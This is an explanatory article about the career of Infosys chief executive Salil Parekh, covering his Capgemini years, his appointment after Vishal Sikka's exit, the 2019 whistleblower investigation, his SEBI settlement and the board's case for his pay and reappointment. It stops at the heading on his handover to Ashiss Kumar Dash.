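# Salil Parekh: from IIT Bombay and Capgemini to chief executive of Infosys

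## What did Salil Parekh do before he joined Infosys?

Before joining Infosys, Salil Parekh worked in the consulting practice of the accounting firm Ernst & Young and then at Capgemini, the French IT services company that bought the practice in 2000. He has been chief executive and managing director of Infosys, India's second-largest IT services company, since January 2018 and is due to hand over to Ashiss Kumar Dash, a long-serving Infosys executive, in April 2027, according to Business Today's *Who is Ashiss Kumar Dash?* (2026).

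An IT services company builds, runs and maintains software and computer systems for other organisations. A bank that wants a new payments system can hire one to write it or to combine software from other suppliers, and may then pay the same company to maintain it for years. Capgemini, in its registration document for 2015 (an annual filing for investors), describes three lines of work: management consulting, designing and installing information systems, and outsourcing, which means running a client's computing for them.

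Clients pay mostly for people's time, so India's much lower salaries changed the business. Offshore delivery means doing a client's work from a lower-cost country, in this case mostly India. A small team stays near the client while a larger one writes and tests the software in a city such as Mumbai or Bengaluru. Indian companies could therefore underbid Western ones, which had to hire in India to match their prices. By 2017 India's IT services sector was worth $154 billion, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2017). Capgemini came to offshore delivery fairly late. It opened its first offshore centre, in Bombay, in 2003, according to the company history in Capgemini's *Document de référence 2015* (2016). By the end of 2015 about 90,000 of its 180,639 employees worked in India. Much of Parekh's reputation before Infosys rests on his part in Capgemini's shift to offshore delivery.

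### Education and Ernst & Young

Parekh earned a B.Tech. in aeronautical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 1986 and master's degrees in computer science and mechanical engineering from Cornell University in 1988, according to IIT Bombay's *Mr. Salil Parekh*. Infosys' company profile, *Salil Parekh*, lists the same subjects and universities.

There seems to be no reliable public account of the next four years. Indiaspora's *Salil Parekh*, a profile from a network for the Indian diaspora, dates the start of his career to 1992, at Ernst & Young. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, gave the same starting year in a report from about 2006. Neither mentions a job between Cornell and Ernst & Young.

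Parekh rose to partner at the firm, which made him a part-owner. The World Economic Forum writes in its profile of him that he "is widely credited for bringing scale and value" to the firm's Indian operations. It gives no figures and doesn't name anyone who credits him, so the claim is hard to assess.

Parekh moved to Capgemini through its purchase of Ernst & Young's consulting business. On 29 February 2000 Cap Gemini, as the company then wrote its name, agreed to pay about $11 billion in shares and cash. The Los Angeles Times' *Cap Gemini to Buy Ernst & Young's Consulting Unit* reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was pressing the big accounting firms to remove conflicts of interest. Selling the consulting arm could resolve that problem for Ernst & Young. Cap Gemini gained a large business in North America, where few clients knew the company.

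Ernst & Young's consulting business had annual revenue of 3.5 billion euros and 18,000 staff, while Cap Gemini had sales of 4.31 billion euros, according to CNNMoney's *Cap Gemini buys E&Y unit* (2000). The partners owned the consulting business, so they had to approve the deal, and they stood to own 36% of the enlarged company. Part of their new stock was subject to five-year retention and forfeiture agreements, according to Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication. These terms gave partners in general a strong reason to stay, though the number of shares Parekh received is not public. Cap Gemini kept Ernst & Young in its name until April 2004, when it became Capgemini.

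Parekh spent about 17 years at Capgemini. In announcing his departure, Capgemini (2017) stated that he joined in 2000 through the Ernst & Young purchase and would leave on 1 January 2018. Two profiles incorrectly give 25 years: the World Economic Forum's has him in leadership positions at Capgemini "for 25 years", and Indiaspora's lists a 25-year career there. That figure is right only if the count starts at Ernst & Young in 1992, and both IIT Bombay and Infosys now spread the 25 years over the two firms. Similar confusion appears in a CIOL report from about 2006, which described Parekh as "with company for 14 years" six years after the sale.

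### North America, India and the acquisitions

Capgemini's departure announcement describes Parekh's first years after the sale only as "various leadership positions". His first clearly described job was chief executive for North America, which he held for about two years until roughly 2006. CIOL credited him with restructuring the business there and turning it around. The World Economic Forum calls him "the architect" of the North American turnaround strategy and says he was instrumental in setting up the region's offshoring.

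Other executives also have a claim to this work. Capgemini's *Appointment of two Chief Operating Officers* (2017), which announced Aiman Ezzat's promotion, credits him with a key role in developing "Booster", the company's turnaround plan for the United States, and the group's offshore strategy. Thierry Delaporte, the other executive in the announcement, was chief financial officer for North America from 2005 to 2008, so he probably overlapped with Parekh there. Parekh did run the region, so none of this contradicts the claim that he led the recovery, but it does make calling him "the architect" look generous.

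Capgemini then moved him to India as executive chairman. It was about to buy Kanbay, an American IT services company that specialised in financial clients and had about 7,000 employees, many of them in India. Paul Hermelin, Capgemini's chief executive, told CIOL that India was "a Group priority" and that combining with Kanbay would need Parekh's experience. Parekh was to merge the two businesses, make India Capgemini's largest country operation and build up consulting for local clients. Ezzat also shares the credit here, since he was on the team that handled the acquisition and integration.

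The Indian press later attached several more purchases to Parekh's name. In Rediff's *Salil Parekh is just what the doc ordered for Infy* (2017), an article that first ran in the newspaper Business Standard, the list consists of Kanbay, Unilever's captive unit in Chennai, the banking software firm Thesys Technologies, and iGATE. (A captive unit is an in-house service centre that a multinational runs for itself. An IT services company that buys one gets the staff and, in most cases, the former owner as a client.)

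iGATE was by far the largest. In April 2015 Capgemini offered $48 a share in cash, or $4 billion in all, with the aim of making North America its biggest market, as Fortune (2015) reported. iGATE had revenue of $1.3 billion in 2014, and 79% of it came from North America. It also had more than 30,000 employees, in the United States, India and, in smaller numbers, elsewhere.

A purchase of this size was a decision for the whole Capgemini group, so Rediff's statement that Parekh "acquired" these companies is shorthand. His connection with iGATE is still plausible, since he ran Capgemini's main North American unit and most of iGATE's clients were there. Srinivas Kandula, formerly iGATE's head of human resources, handled the integration in India. Capgemini's registration document names him as chief executive of Capgemini India and lists merging the two Indian workforces as his main task.

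### From 800 people to 80,000

In the Business Standard article, Raghu Krishnan also wrote that Parekh "grew the firm's India team from 800 people to 80,000" at Capgemini. Krishnan gave no dates for either figure. The order of magnitude is right, but a good part of the growth came from acquisitions.

Hermelin told reporters that Capgemini had 60,000 employees in India before iGATE and 85,000 with it, and then added 5,000 "organically", according to Business Insider India's *Capgemini to make India the epicentre of its operations*. So iGATE added about 25,000 people in India. Rediff's figure for iGATE is higher, at 35,000, but the company also had staff in the United States and other countries, which probably explains most of the gap.

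On Hermelin's numbers, iGATE accounts for a little under a third of the increase from 800 to 80,000, and without iGATE Capgemini could not have reached 80,000 when it did. Adding all 7,000 Kanbay employees brings the share to about two-fifths, or slightly more than half with Rediff's figure of 35,000 for iGATE. Both of these shares are too high, because some Kanbay employees worked outside India. Counting the Unilever and Thesys staff would raise the share further.

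The remaining growth is still very large. Even after allowing for Kanbay, going from 800 to 60,000 people before iGATE meant recruiting around 50,000 more than left. The Economic Times, as excerpted in Everest Group's *Salil Parekh*, reported that Capgemini had achieved ten times the growth Parekh had promised Pierre-Yves Cros, later its head of strategy. It is harder to say how much of this was Parekh's own doing. He was not in day-to-day charge of India for the whole period. Capgemini's *Executive Committee*, the list of top managers from its 2014 annual report, gives Aruna Jayanthi as head of India, and by the end of 2015 Kandula held the post. Rediff's statement that Parekh spent 15 of his 17 Capgemini years carrying out Hermelin's plans in India is also hard to reconcile with his two years running North America and his later, wider job.

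That later job was Application Services One, one of two units that built and maintained software for clients. In 2014 it covered North America, the United Kingdom, Asia-Pacific and the financial services sector. Capgemini reorganised at the start of 2016, and financial services then stood as a separate unit under Delaporte. Parekh kept the three regions, under the name AppsOne, and supervised three other businesses:

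- Sogeti, a subsidiary offering technology services through local offices in around fifteen countries
- Infrastructure Services, which installed and maintained clients' computing equipment and networks
- Cloud Foundation Services, a department that helped clients move their systems to cloud computing

He also sat on the Group Executive Board, a seven-member management committee that drew up the group's broad strategy and made sure the business units carried it out. Some press reports call him a member of Capgemini's "board", which readers could take to mean the board of directors. The 2015 filing does not list him among the company's directors.

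### Deputy chief executive, and the succession

Early in 2015 Capgemini gave Parekh the title *directeur général adjoint*. He was not the company's second-in-command, though the Indian press translated the title as "deputy CEO" and many accounts of his career repeat the phrase.

Parekh shared the title with other executives, who received it at the same time. According to the Economic Times extract, he got it "along with four others", which makes five holders. *Capgemini inducts Vemuri into top management body*, by Bibhu Ranjan Mishra in Businessstandard in July 2015, named only Parekh, Patrick Nicolet and Olivier Sevillia. Five is plausible because the management committee then had six members, including Hermelin, the chief executive. Perhaps everyone below him got the title, but nothing from Capgemini confirms it.

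Capgemini used the title quite freely. Its *Document de référence 2011* (2012) gives it to the finance chief, Nicolas Dufourcq. The 2015 filing gives it to Jean-Philippe Bol, a manager in Sevillia's unit who did not sit on the Group Executive Board. Parekh's entry in that filing describes his responsibilities but omits the title.

In 2017 Hermelin told shareholders that he was preparing a handover, and on 11 October the board appointed Delaporte and Ezzat as *directeurs généraux délégués*, with effect from 1 January 2018. Capgemini translated the title as "Chief Operating Officers". Delaporte was to take charge of the group's transformation and Ezzat of its performance. Their title resembled Parekh's, *directeur général adjoint*, but differed in rank and legal standing. Capgemini's *Nomination de deux directeurs généraux délégués* (2017) specified that the two men became *mandataires sociaux*,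 or corporate officers. Parekh's title had not given him that status. In the filing for 2015, the year he received it, Hermelin is the only executive corporate officer. Capgemini also stated that the new appointments, which did not include Parekh, were part of preparing the transition at the top.

Parekh left Capgemini within three months. On 2 December 2017, the day Infosys named him its next chief executive, Capgemini announced that he had chosen to go "in the context of the recent managerial evolutions", meaning the October appointments. The two sides had agreed on his departure, and he had already given up his responsibilities. Hermelin thanked him and singled out his contribution to the group's development in India and the United States.

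Rediff reported more bluntly that Parekh had "lost out in the race to succeed Hermelin" and quit. Capgemini never said that Parekh had been a candidate, and Rediff cited no source for the race, so we can only infer whether he wanted the job. But Capgemini did link his exit to the October changes, which had put two colleagues from the same committee ahead of him, and that is consistent with Rediff's account.

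## Why did Infosys choose Parekh after Vishal Sikka left?

The Infosys board wanted a chief executive who knew the IT services business, had run large teams in India and could work with the company's founders. Parekh's predecessor, Vishal Sikka, had come from a software maker and ran Infosys from California. He resigned in August 2017 after a long public feud with the founders. Parekh's years at Capgemini met the first two requirements, but his relations with the founders were untested.

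### The feud with the founders

Until 2014, only co-founders had served as chief executive of Infosys. Sikka, a former executive board member at the German software company SAP, took over that August. N. R. Narayana Murthy, the best-known founder and then executive chairman, called him "an ideal choice to lead Infosys" in the company's announcement (Infosys, 2014). Murthy then left the board, though the founders kept nearly 13% of the shares.

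Krishnan writes in *Nandan Nilekani to ease Infosys' new CEO Salil Parekh's transition* that Sikka's first months went smoothly. Sikka then brought in his own team, and his American style of management annoyed long-serving employees in India. He worked from Palo Alto, while three-quarters of employees were in India.

The founders' public complaints were mostly about money. They objected to private jet flights, the rent for Sikka's US office, the price of a takeover and the payouts to departing executives, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Infosys Turns to Capgemini’s Parekh to Juggle Problems with Founders* (2017). They also questioned a pay rise for Sikka and for Pravin Rao, the chief operating officer, according to Fortune's *Infosys CEO Vishal Sikka Has Resigned Amid a ‘Drumbeat of Distractions’* (2017).

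Much of the argument concerned Panaya, a software company Infosys had bought under Sikka. Anonymous letters accused management of wrongdoing. The board hired outside law firms to investigate, announced in June 2017 that the allegations had no merit, and refused to publish the investigators' report.

Sikka resigned on 18 August. In his email to the board, printed in full in BloombergQuint's *Vishal Sikka’s Resignation Letter To Infosys Board* (2017), he complained of "false, baseless, malicious and increasingly personal attacks". He wrote that independent investigations had repeatedly disproved the allegations and that he had spent hundreds of hours dealing with the "noise". He blamed "the very people from whom we all expected the most steadfast support" for amplifying the attacks, but did not name Murthy.

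In statements reproduced in DeshGujarat's *Official press statements by Infosys on Vishal Sikka’s resignation* (2017), the board named Murthy's "continuous assault" as the main reason Sikka resigned. It also accused Murthy of demanding policy changes and board seats for particular people, and of threatening to criticise the directors publicly if they refused. Murthy answered that, as a shareholder, he had wanted only good governance, according to Udayavani's *'Vishal' shake up at Infosys; Sikka logs out as CEO* (2017). Both sides were in the middle of a quarrel when they said these things, and the board softened its account within a week.

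Infosys shares fell nearly 10% that day, to their lowest level since Sikka took over, and the company lost $3.45 billion in market value. The business was in much better condition than the fall in its share price suggested. Quarterly revenue had risen from $2.13 billion to $2.65 billion under Sikka, and the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was 24.1%. But growth was slowing, and revenue in the latest quarter, multiplied by four, was only about half of the $20 billion a year that Sikka had aimed to reach by 2020.

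### Nilekani returns

The board first planned to keep Sikka as executive vice chairman, on a salary of $1 a year, until a new chief executive arrived. Rao would be interim chief executive and report to him. This arrangement ended after six days, on 24 August, when Infosys (2017) announced that Nandan Nilekani, another co-founder, was returning as non-executive chairman. Sikka left the board, along with the chairman, R. Seshasayee, and two other directors. Rao stayed on as interim chief executive.

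Nilekani had run Infosys from 2002 to 2007 and then led Aadhaar, the Indian government's digital identity programme. He had kept silent throughout the public feud. At Infosys' *Press Conference Call* (2017) on 25 August, he told reporters that the board, the founders and many large shareholders had asked him to take the post, and that his goal was to "build consensus, bring stability". The same day, the board said it had not meant to cause Murthy "any personal distress or anguish", according to Infosys' *Outcome of Board Meeting* (2017).

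Nilekani promised to read the investigators' findings himself. Business Standard reported that in October he cleared the earlier management and made peace with Murthy, agreeing to consult him as part of the company's contacts with shareholders. This made the chief executive's job much more attractive, since a newcomer would no longer inherit an open dispute over Panaya.

Two directors, Ravi Venkatesan and D. N. Prahlad, meanwhile worked with Rao on strategy through the committee of directors. The board had created this committee in April 2017, four months before Sikka resigned, according to Infosys' *Corporate Governance Report* (2017). Under Nilekani, it was to review Sikka's many initiatives and combine them into a single plan by October. The board dissolved the committee on 12 January 2018, ten days after Parekh started. Infosys' *Outcome of the Board Meeting* (2018) gives his appointment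 as the reason. Parekh could therefore draw up his own strategy without the committee working alongside him.

### The search

The board's nomination and remuneration committee, which proposes the chief executive and their pay, ran the search. It was headed by Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who also chaired the drug company Biocon. Egon Zehnder, a recruitment firm that had looked for outside candidates in the 2014 search, helped her. Nilekani said the committee would consider Infosys managers, outsiders and "alumni", former employees who had gone on to lead other companies.

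An outsider looked unlikely at first. Three people familiar with the 2014 search told Reuters they expected the search for Sikka's successor to be even harder, and one saw "very little chance" of an external candidate (Fortune, 2017). Infosys eventually chose Parekh over internal candidates and former Infosys executives whom observers had considered the front runners (Rai, *New CEO Aims to Steady Troubled Infosys*, Bloomberg, 2017).

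According to Krishnan, Nilekani and Mazumdar-Shaw had asked Egon Zehnder for someone who had built and led large offshore teams in India. Few executives outside the Indian companies fitted that description as well as Parekh. Mazumdar-Shaw said the committee had also looked at candidates' understanding of the sector, the changes they had made in their organisations and their record on growth.

She gave more of her reasons in an interview for BloombergQuint's *Salil Parekh ‘Holistically’ A Good Candidate For Infosys CEO* (2017). She considered Parekh the best available candidate because he understood the business and had worked at a large multinational. She described him as soft-spoken but very determined. She also thought it would help that he would live in Bengaluru, where Infosys has its headquarters.

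The board announced the appointment on Saturday 2 December 2017, effective 2 January. Nilekani praised Parekh's record of "executing business turnarounds and managing very successful acquisitions" in Infosys' *Outcome of the Board meeting* (2017). He told Bloomberg that Parekh would fit into the Infosys culture and still make the changes the company needed. Rao returned as chief operating officer, so Parekh had an experienced insider to work with.

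The board may already have known of Parekh. Rediff reported that his name had "cropped up" in 2014, when Murthy led the search that ended with Sikka. The article cites no source and doesn't say whether anyone interviewed Parekh, so it's unclear how seriously he was considered. If the report is right, Infosys could have considered a services executive in 2014 but preferred Sikka, who came from the software products business.

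### The case for Parekh, and the doubts

Ankur Rudra, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, blamed the slowdown at Infosys on "patchy execution rather than strategy" and wrote that the company needed an "execution focused leader who understands services and can build consensus". An unnamed Capgemini colleague described Parekh to Business Standard in similar terms, as someone who could get people with differing views to agree and deliver. However, colleagues rarely criticize a person who has just been appointed.

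Rai quotes a more commercial argument from Sudheer Guntupalli of the brokerage Ambit Capital. Parekh had worked in both consulting and outsourcing, so he could use consulting projects to win better-paid technology work from the same clients. Infosys also had more than $5 billion in cash, and Parekh had experience of large acquisitions.

Reuters also compared the two companies' growth in North America, the most important market for Infosys. In the latest quarter, Capgemini's revenue there had grown by 6.9%, while Infosys's had grown by 3.9%. Reuters described that market as largely under Parekh's watch at Capgemini. The gap was a problem for whoever took over Infosys.

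The comparison is much weaker as evidence about Parekh himself. It covers a single quarter, presumably July to September 2017, when Infosys's chief executive quit. The two companies also had different clients and sold a different mix of services. Parekh didn't control all of Capgemini's North American revenue, since Thierry Delaporte ran the separate financial services unit. The business Parekh was leaving had recently grown faster than the one he was joining, but the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to him, or whether he could repeat that growth with another company's staff and clients.

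Some of the doubts about Parekh arose because he had never led a listed company. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told The Hindu that Parekh therefore had some "gearing up to do". Gogia pointed out to Business Standard that Sikka had lacked the same experience. He thought Nilekani's protection would make "a huge difference".

Investors worried more about the founders. R. K. Gupta of Taurus Asset Management, which owned Infosys shares, said that Parekh would have to keep a good rapport with them and take care of corporate governance. Parekh had an advantage that Sikka had lacked in his later years at the company, because Nilekani, one of the founders, was now chairman and had helped to choose him. This could have constrained Parekh if the two had disagreed.

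Investors welcomed the appointment. Infosys shares rose on Monday 4 December, the first trading day after the announcement, by nearly 4% according to Reuters and 2.8% according to Bloomberg. The two agencies probably took their prices at different times of day. A rise of this size is a poor guide to how an appointment will turn out. *India's Infosys shares up after new chief named* (2014) reports that the shares also climbed by as much as 3.77% on the day the company named Sikka.

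### The first months

Murthy welcomed the appointment in a short statement, saying "I am happy that Infosys has appointed Mr. Salil Parekh as the CEO." He had been much warmer about Sikka in 2014, so the statement did not guarantee peace. The founders' group gave firmer evidence of support in the shareholder ballot that closed on 20 February 2018, casting all of its 281.7 million votes for Parekh, according to Infosys' *Results of Postal Ballot and E-voting* (2018).

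Parekh received 98% of the votes, or about 97.5% excluding the founders' votes. About 32 million votes went against him, while fewer than 300,000 on the same ballot opposed Rao's return to his old post. The resolution on Parekh also covered the pay and other terms of his five-year contract (Infosys, *Postal Ballot Notice*, 2018), whereas Rao kept his existing terms. At least some of the opponents may therefore have objected to Parekh's contract terms rather than to his appointment.

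Parekh spent much of his first three months meeting clients and employees. On 13 April 2018, with the annual results, he outlined a strategy under the slogan "Navigate Your Next". He presented it in more detail to analysts in Mumbai ten days later. The transcript, Infosys' *Analyst Meet* (2018), lists four "pillars":

- **Scale Agile Digital:** expand newer work such as data analysis, cloud computing, cyber-security and the design of apps. It already brought in $2.8 billion a year, or 25.5% of revenue.
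- **Energize the Core:** use automation and artificial intelligence in the older business of building and maintaining clients' systems.
- **Reskill people:** train existing employees for the newer work.
- **Expand localization:** hire and train more people in the United States, Europe and Australia. The US government was then looking more closely at the work visas that Indian companies used to send engineers there.

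Parekh told the analysts that the market for the first pillar's digital services was worth at least $160 billion and growing by at least 15% a year. He took these estimates from outside analysts.

Most of this was consistent with Sikka's plans. The second pillar relied on Nia, an artificial intelligence platform Infosys launched under Sikka. At Infosys' *Press Call* (2018), a reporter asked how the strategy differed from what the company had been saying for three or four years. Parekh replied that Infosys would focus on expanding a business that clients already wanted, and would support this by spending on sales, training, digital skills and US staff. He was in effect promising better execution, which Rudra had said Infosys needed.

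Parekh did break with the past by putting Panaya up for sale, together with Skava, another company Infosys had acquired. Infosys also wrote down Panaya's value by $18 million in the group's accounts. When Bibhu Ranjan Mishra of Business Standard asked whether the controversy was behind the decision, Parekh answered that the company had measured all its businesses against a set of criteria and these two had not met them. He did not address the controversy, but a sale would also remove the acquisition at the centre of the feud.

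With the new spending, Infosys forecast an operating margin of 22–24% for the fiscal year to March 2019, down from the previous range of 23–25%, according to Infosys' *Earnings Call* (2018). It expected revenue to grow by 6–8% in constant currency (as if exchange rates had not moved), compared with 5.8% the year before. Business Today (2018) reported that the shares fell nearly 4% after the results, which suggests investors had hoped for more.

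Infosys had already dropped its $20 billion target before Parekh arrived. He instead gave analysts a three-year plan to stabilise the company in the first year, build momentum in the second and accelerate in the third.

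## Why did the Infosys board keep Parekh, and when does he leave?

The Infosys board reappointed Parekh in 2022, mainly because the company's shares had done better under him than those of any rival on its list. The board had also stood by him in 2019 and 2020, when anonymous complainants accused him of misconduct. His second contract ends on 31 March 2027, and Ashiss Kumar Dash is due to take over the next day.

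### Two contracts

Parekh's first contract was for five years from 2 January 2018. It included an option to renew for three more years and required him to retire at 60 unless the board extended his term, according to the ballot notice Infosys sent to shareholders that month.

The board replaced this contract six months before it expired. On 21 May 2022 it approved a new term from 1 July 2022 to 31 March 2027, according to Infosys' *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2022). Parekh was 57, so the new contract would keep him in the job past the old retirement age. It also ran 15 months beyond the latest date the option would have allowed. The board's nomination and remuneration committee approved share grants for 94 other executives at the same time, to retain them.

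Parekh's second contract lasts four years and nine months, though press reports often call it a five-year term, as NDTV did in May 2026. By the end of it he will have led Infosys for nine years and three months. He has been reappointed as chief executive only once. Shareholders voted on him again in 2023 and 2025 because executive directors at Infosys periodically give up their board seats and stand for them again. Infosys (2025) left the end date of his contract unchanged.

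Parekh's pay did change between the two contracts. In 2018 his target pay, the amount he would receive for meeting his targets, was Rs 32.5 crore a year (a crore is ten million). Much of it was in restricted stock units, which are company shares that an executive receives later if time or performance conditions are met. Infosys' *Notice of the 38th Annual General Meeting (AGM) and Annual Report 2018-19* (2019) proposed giving Parekh a further Rs 10 crore of stock units each year and cutting his wait for an existing annual grant of Rs 13 crore from three years to one. Shareholders approved both changes, which raised his target pay to Rs 42.5 crore.

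### The 2019 complaints

On 30 September 2019 an Infosys director received two anonymous complaints. One, dated 20 September, was titled "Disturbing unethical practices". The other was undated and dealt largely with Parekh's travel to the United States and Mumbai, according to a statement by Nilekani that Infosys (2019) published. A third letter, apparently addressed to a US whistleblower office, referred to emails and voice recordings that supported the allegations. Nilekani said the company had not received the emails or recordings.

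According to DQIndia, the September letter accused Parekh and the chief financial officer, Nilanjan Roy, of asking staff to take risks and change policies so that the treasury, which manages the company's cash, would show more profit. The investigators' findings suggest that the complainants also claimed that large contracts had skipped the approval process, that Infosys had booked revenue improperly, and that the two executives had kept employees from showing data on these contracts to the board or the auditors. They also appear to have questioned Parekh's US taxes, his bonus, his attendance at board meetings and his remarks about other directors.

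The audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, hired the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas to investigate. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) helped with computer forensics and accounting. Parekh and Roy had no part in overseeing the inquiry. The investigators interviewed 77 people and reviewed more than 210,000 documents.

On 10 January 2020 the committee concluded that the allegations were "substantially without merit", and Infosys (2020) published findings on nearly all of them. The investigators found no evidence that Parekh had bypassed contract approvals or interfered with treasury policy. They also rejected all the personal allegations against him. Infosys did not have to correct its past accounts.

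The investigators found some faults. Staff had sought approval for one large deal only after the fact. In another deal, Infosys had wrongly accounted for a service credit, a reduction owed to the client. Over three quarters, it had reversed the necessary provisions or failed to make them, which would have helped with weak revenue and pressure on margins. Infosys put the effect at 0.02–0.03% and said it would have met its forecasts anyway. The complainants seem to have had a point about the accounting for at least one contract, but the published findings don't identify who made the accounting decision.

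The audit committee belonged to the same board that had hired Parekh, so the outside inquiries are a useful check on its conclusion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended its investigation in March 2020, and Infosys expected no further action (Infosys, *Company statement*, 2020). Mohapatra (2020), in *Clean chit for Infosys from US SEC on whistleblower case*, wrote that the SEC had "fully cleared" the company, which goes further than Infosys' own statement that the investigation was over. In May, a shareholder in the United States who had sued Infosys and some of its officers dropped the case but kept the right to sue again (Infosys, *Class Action Lawsuit Dismissed*, 2020).

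The outcome in India is less clear. Mohapatra, in *Whistleblower case*, reported that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, was running its own investigation. In March 2020 Infosys said it had answered all the questions from Indian authorities and would keep cooperating, but it did not report a conclusion.

Nilekani publicly backed Parekh when the audit committee reported, and credited him with "reinvigorating the organization". The board was also more open about these complaints than it had been about the Panaya affair. This time it published a summary of the investigation, including the findings that were awkward for the company.

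### The settlement with SEBI

Parekh later settled a separate case with SEBI over the company's controls against insider trading, or trading shares on information the public doesn't have. SEBI did not accuse Parekh himself of insider trading.

The case concerned a contract with Vanguard, a US asset manager, which Infosys announced on 14 July 2020. Infosys had not classified the news beforehand as "unpublished price sensitive information", which companies must keep confidential, and SEBI's investigators concluded that it should have. Indian rules make the chief executive responsible for controls on such information, and in August 2023 SEBI sent Parekh a formal notice of the alleged violation.

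Parekh paid 2.5 million rupees (around $30,000) to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to SEBI's *Settlement Order in Settlement Application No. 7401 of 2023*, dated 26 June 2024. He told SEBI that Infosys had turned its practice for identifying sensitive information into a written policy, with the board's approval.

In January 2025 SEBI barred two other people from the securities market for a year over insider trading in Infosys shares, according to NSE's *SEBI Order in the matter of Insider Trading Activities of Certain Entities* (2025). They were probably the two whose trading prompted the original investigation in 2021.

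Parekh paid about 0.3% of his annual pay in the case, which concerned a procedural failure. SEBI's notice came more than a year after his reappointment, so it can't have affected the board's decision.

### What Parekh earns

The new contract raised Parekh's target pay by 88%, from Rs 42.5 crore to Rs 79.75 crore a year, or about $10 million at the time. Infosys' *Notice of the 41st Annual General Meeting* (2022) lists each part of his pay. The table, in crore rupees a year, also includes his original 2018 terms.

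| Part of the pay | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed salary | 6.50 | 6.50 | 8.00 |
| Stock units that depend only on time | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Annual cash bonus | 9.75 | 9.75 | 17.00 |
| Stock units for strategic goals | 13.00 | 13.00 | 34.75 |
| Stock units under the 2019 share plan | – | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Stock units for environmental, social and governance goals | – | – | 2.00 |
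| Stock units for long-term shareholder return | – | – | 5.00 |
| **Total target pay** | **32.50** | **42.50** | **79.75** |

The 2018 column leaves out one-off stock units worth Rs 9.75 crore, spread over two years, and a one-off bonus of Rs 2.38 crore for Parekh's first three months. His annual target pay had risen by 145% from those original terms.

Only Rs 11 crore of the new total, just under 14%, is fixed, made up of the salary and the stock units that depend on time alone. Parekh would receive only that amount if he missed every minimum target. The cash bonus depends on measures such as revenue growth and operating margin, and can reach 125% of its target.

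The largest part, Rs 34.75 crore, depends on strategic goals that the board or its committee sets each year. These include growth in digital revenue, growth in the number of very large clients, employee satisfaction, and succession plans for important jobs. This gives the directors a lot of discretion over what counts as good performance.

The long-term grant has a stricter test, which compares Infosys's total shareholder return (the change in the share price plus dividends) with the returns of rivals and stock market indices. Parekh gets all of these shares if Infosys ranks in the top quarter, fewer if it ranks between the top quarter and the middle, and none if it ranks below the middle. But the grant makes up only 6% of his target pay. The 2019 plan also uses shareholder return, along with operating measures.

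Parekh's actual pay each year can differ greatly from the target. The published total includes stock units at their market value when he exercises them (turns them into shares), so he gains if the share price has risen since the company granted them. In the fiscal year to March 2022 (FY22), before the new contract began, Parekh received Rs 71.02 crore, of which Rs 52.33 crore came from exercised stock units. His target was then Rs 42.5 crore.

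Parekh's latest reported pay was Rs 82.60 crore for FY26, up from Rs 80.62 crore the year before, according to Outlook Business. It consisted of Rs 8.50 crore in fixed pay, Rs 23.35 crore in bonuses and Rs 50.75 crore from exercised stock units. In dollars, his pay fell from $9.44 million to $8.69 million because the rupee had weakened, NDTV reported.

Infosys justified the 2022 pay increase partly by comparing Parekh's pay with that of the heads of ten competitors. Egon Zehnder, which had helped to find him in 2017, analysed the figures, and Infosys concluded that his new target pay was around the median. Six of the ten companies, including Accenture and IBM, had their headquarters outside India. The board argued that the comparison was right because almost 87% of revenue came from North America and Europe. Parekh looks much better paid when compared with his Indian counterparts. In FY25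 the chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, earned Rs 26.52 crore and the head of Wipro about Rs 53.64 crore, according to Outlook Business.

The board also expected criticism of the pay gap between Parekh and his employees. In FY22 he received 872 times the median employee's pay, or 229 times excluding shares. Infosys replied that only senior staff receive shares, so the ratio grows when the share price rises. That explains the ratio, but it also means most employees had no share grants to give them part of the gains the board was rewarding. The ratio was 742 in FY26.

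### Did the share price justify the package?

The board's main evidence was Infosys's total shareholder return of 314%, including dividends, between 2 January 2018, when Parekh started, and 31 March 2022. Over the same period, the Nifty index of large Indian companies returned 77% and the S&P 500 index of large US companies 117% in rupees. In the four years before Parekh, Infosys had returned 30%, compared with a median of 47% among its competitors.

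The end date made the return look better. Infosys doesn't give its share price on 31 March 2022, but the increase in market value it reports implies a price of roughly Rs 1,900. By 30 April, three weeks before the board approved the package, the price was about Rs 1,572. Measured to that date, the return would have been closer to 240%, still about twice the S&P figure. The end of March was a natural choice because it closes the fiscal year.

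The pandemic matters more, because companies spent heavily on moving their systems online and investors bid up the shares of businesses that could help them. The number of stock units Parekh received in May 2018 implies a price of about Rs 599, adjusted for a later issue of bonus shares. On 24 March 2020 the shares closed at Rs 600, as Mohapatra reported, even after jumping 14% that day. The price was therefore almost unchanged after nearly two years, and almost the whole rise from May 2018 came afterwards. March 2020 makes for a harsh comparison because stock markets had just crashed, but it still shows how much of the 314% depended on the two years that followed.

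Profit also grew far more slowly than the share price. It rose 38%, from Rs 16,029 crore in FY18 to Rs 22,110 crore in FY22, while revenue rose 72%. Most of the shareholders' return therefore came from investors paying more for each rupee of profit. They may have paid more partly because they trusted Parekh, but they were also betting on a boom in technology spending that he had not caused.

A comparison with other IT services companies is fairer, because they benefited from the same boom. Infosys had the highest return of the group, which is good evidence that it did better than the pandemic alone would explain. It is hard to tell how much better, because the board gave the competitors' median for the years before Parekh but not for his tenure.

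Infosys also made a weaker argument, that the strategic grant of Rs 34.75 crore would buy about 221,000 stock units, almost the same as the 217,200 that Rs 13 crore had bought in 2018. The board presented this as a sign of how much value the company had gained. But Parekh had already profited from the higher share price through his earlier shares, and keeping the number of new ones roughly constant raised the value of each year's grant as well.

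On the whole, the record gave the board good reason to keep Parekh. Revenue growth had sped up, the number of clients worth at least $100 million a year had risen from 20 to 38, and the company had been stable after the turmoil of 2017. The directors called continuity "critical". The case for nearly doubling his target pay was weaker because it relied heavily on a share price near its pandemic peak. On 25 June 2022, shareholders approved the contract and the pay in a single vote, so they could not keep Parekh and reject the package. The new contract took effect on 1 July.

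### The handover to Dash

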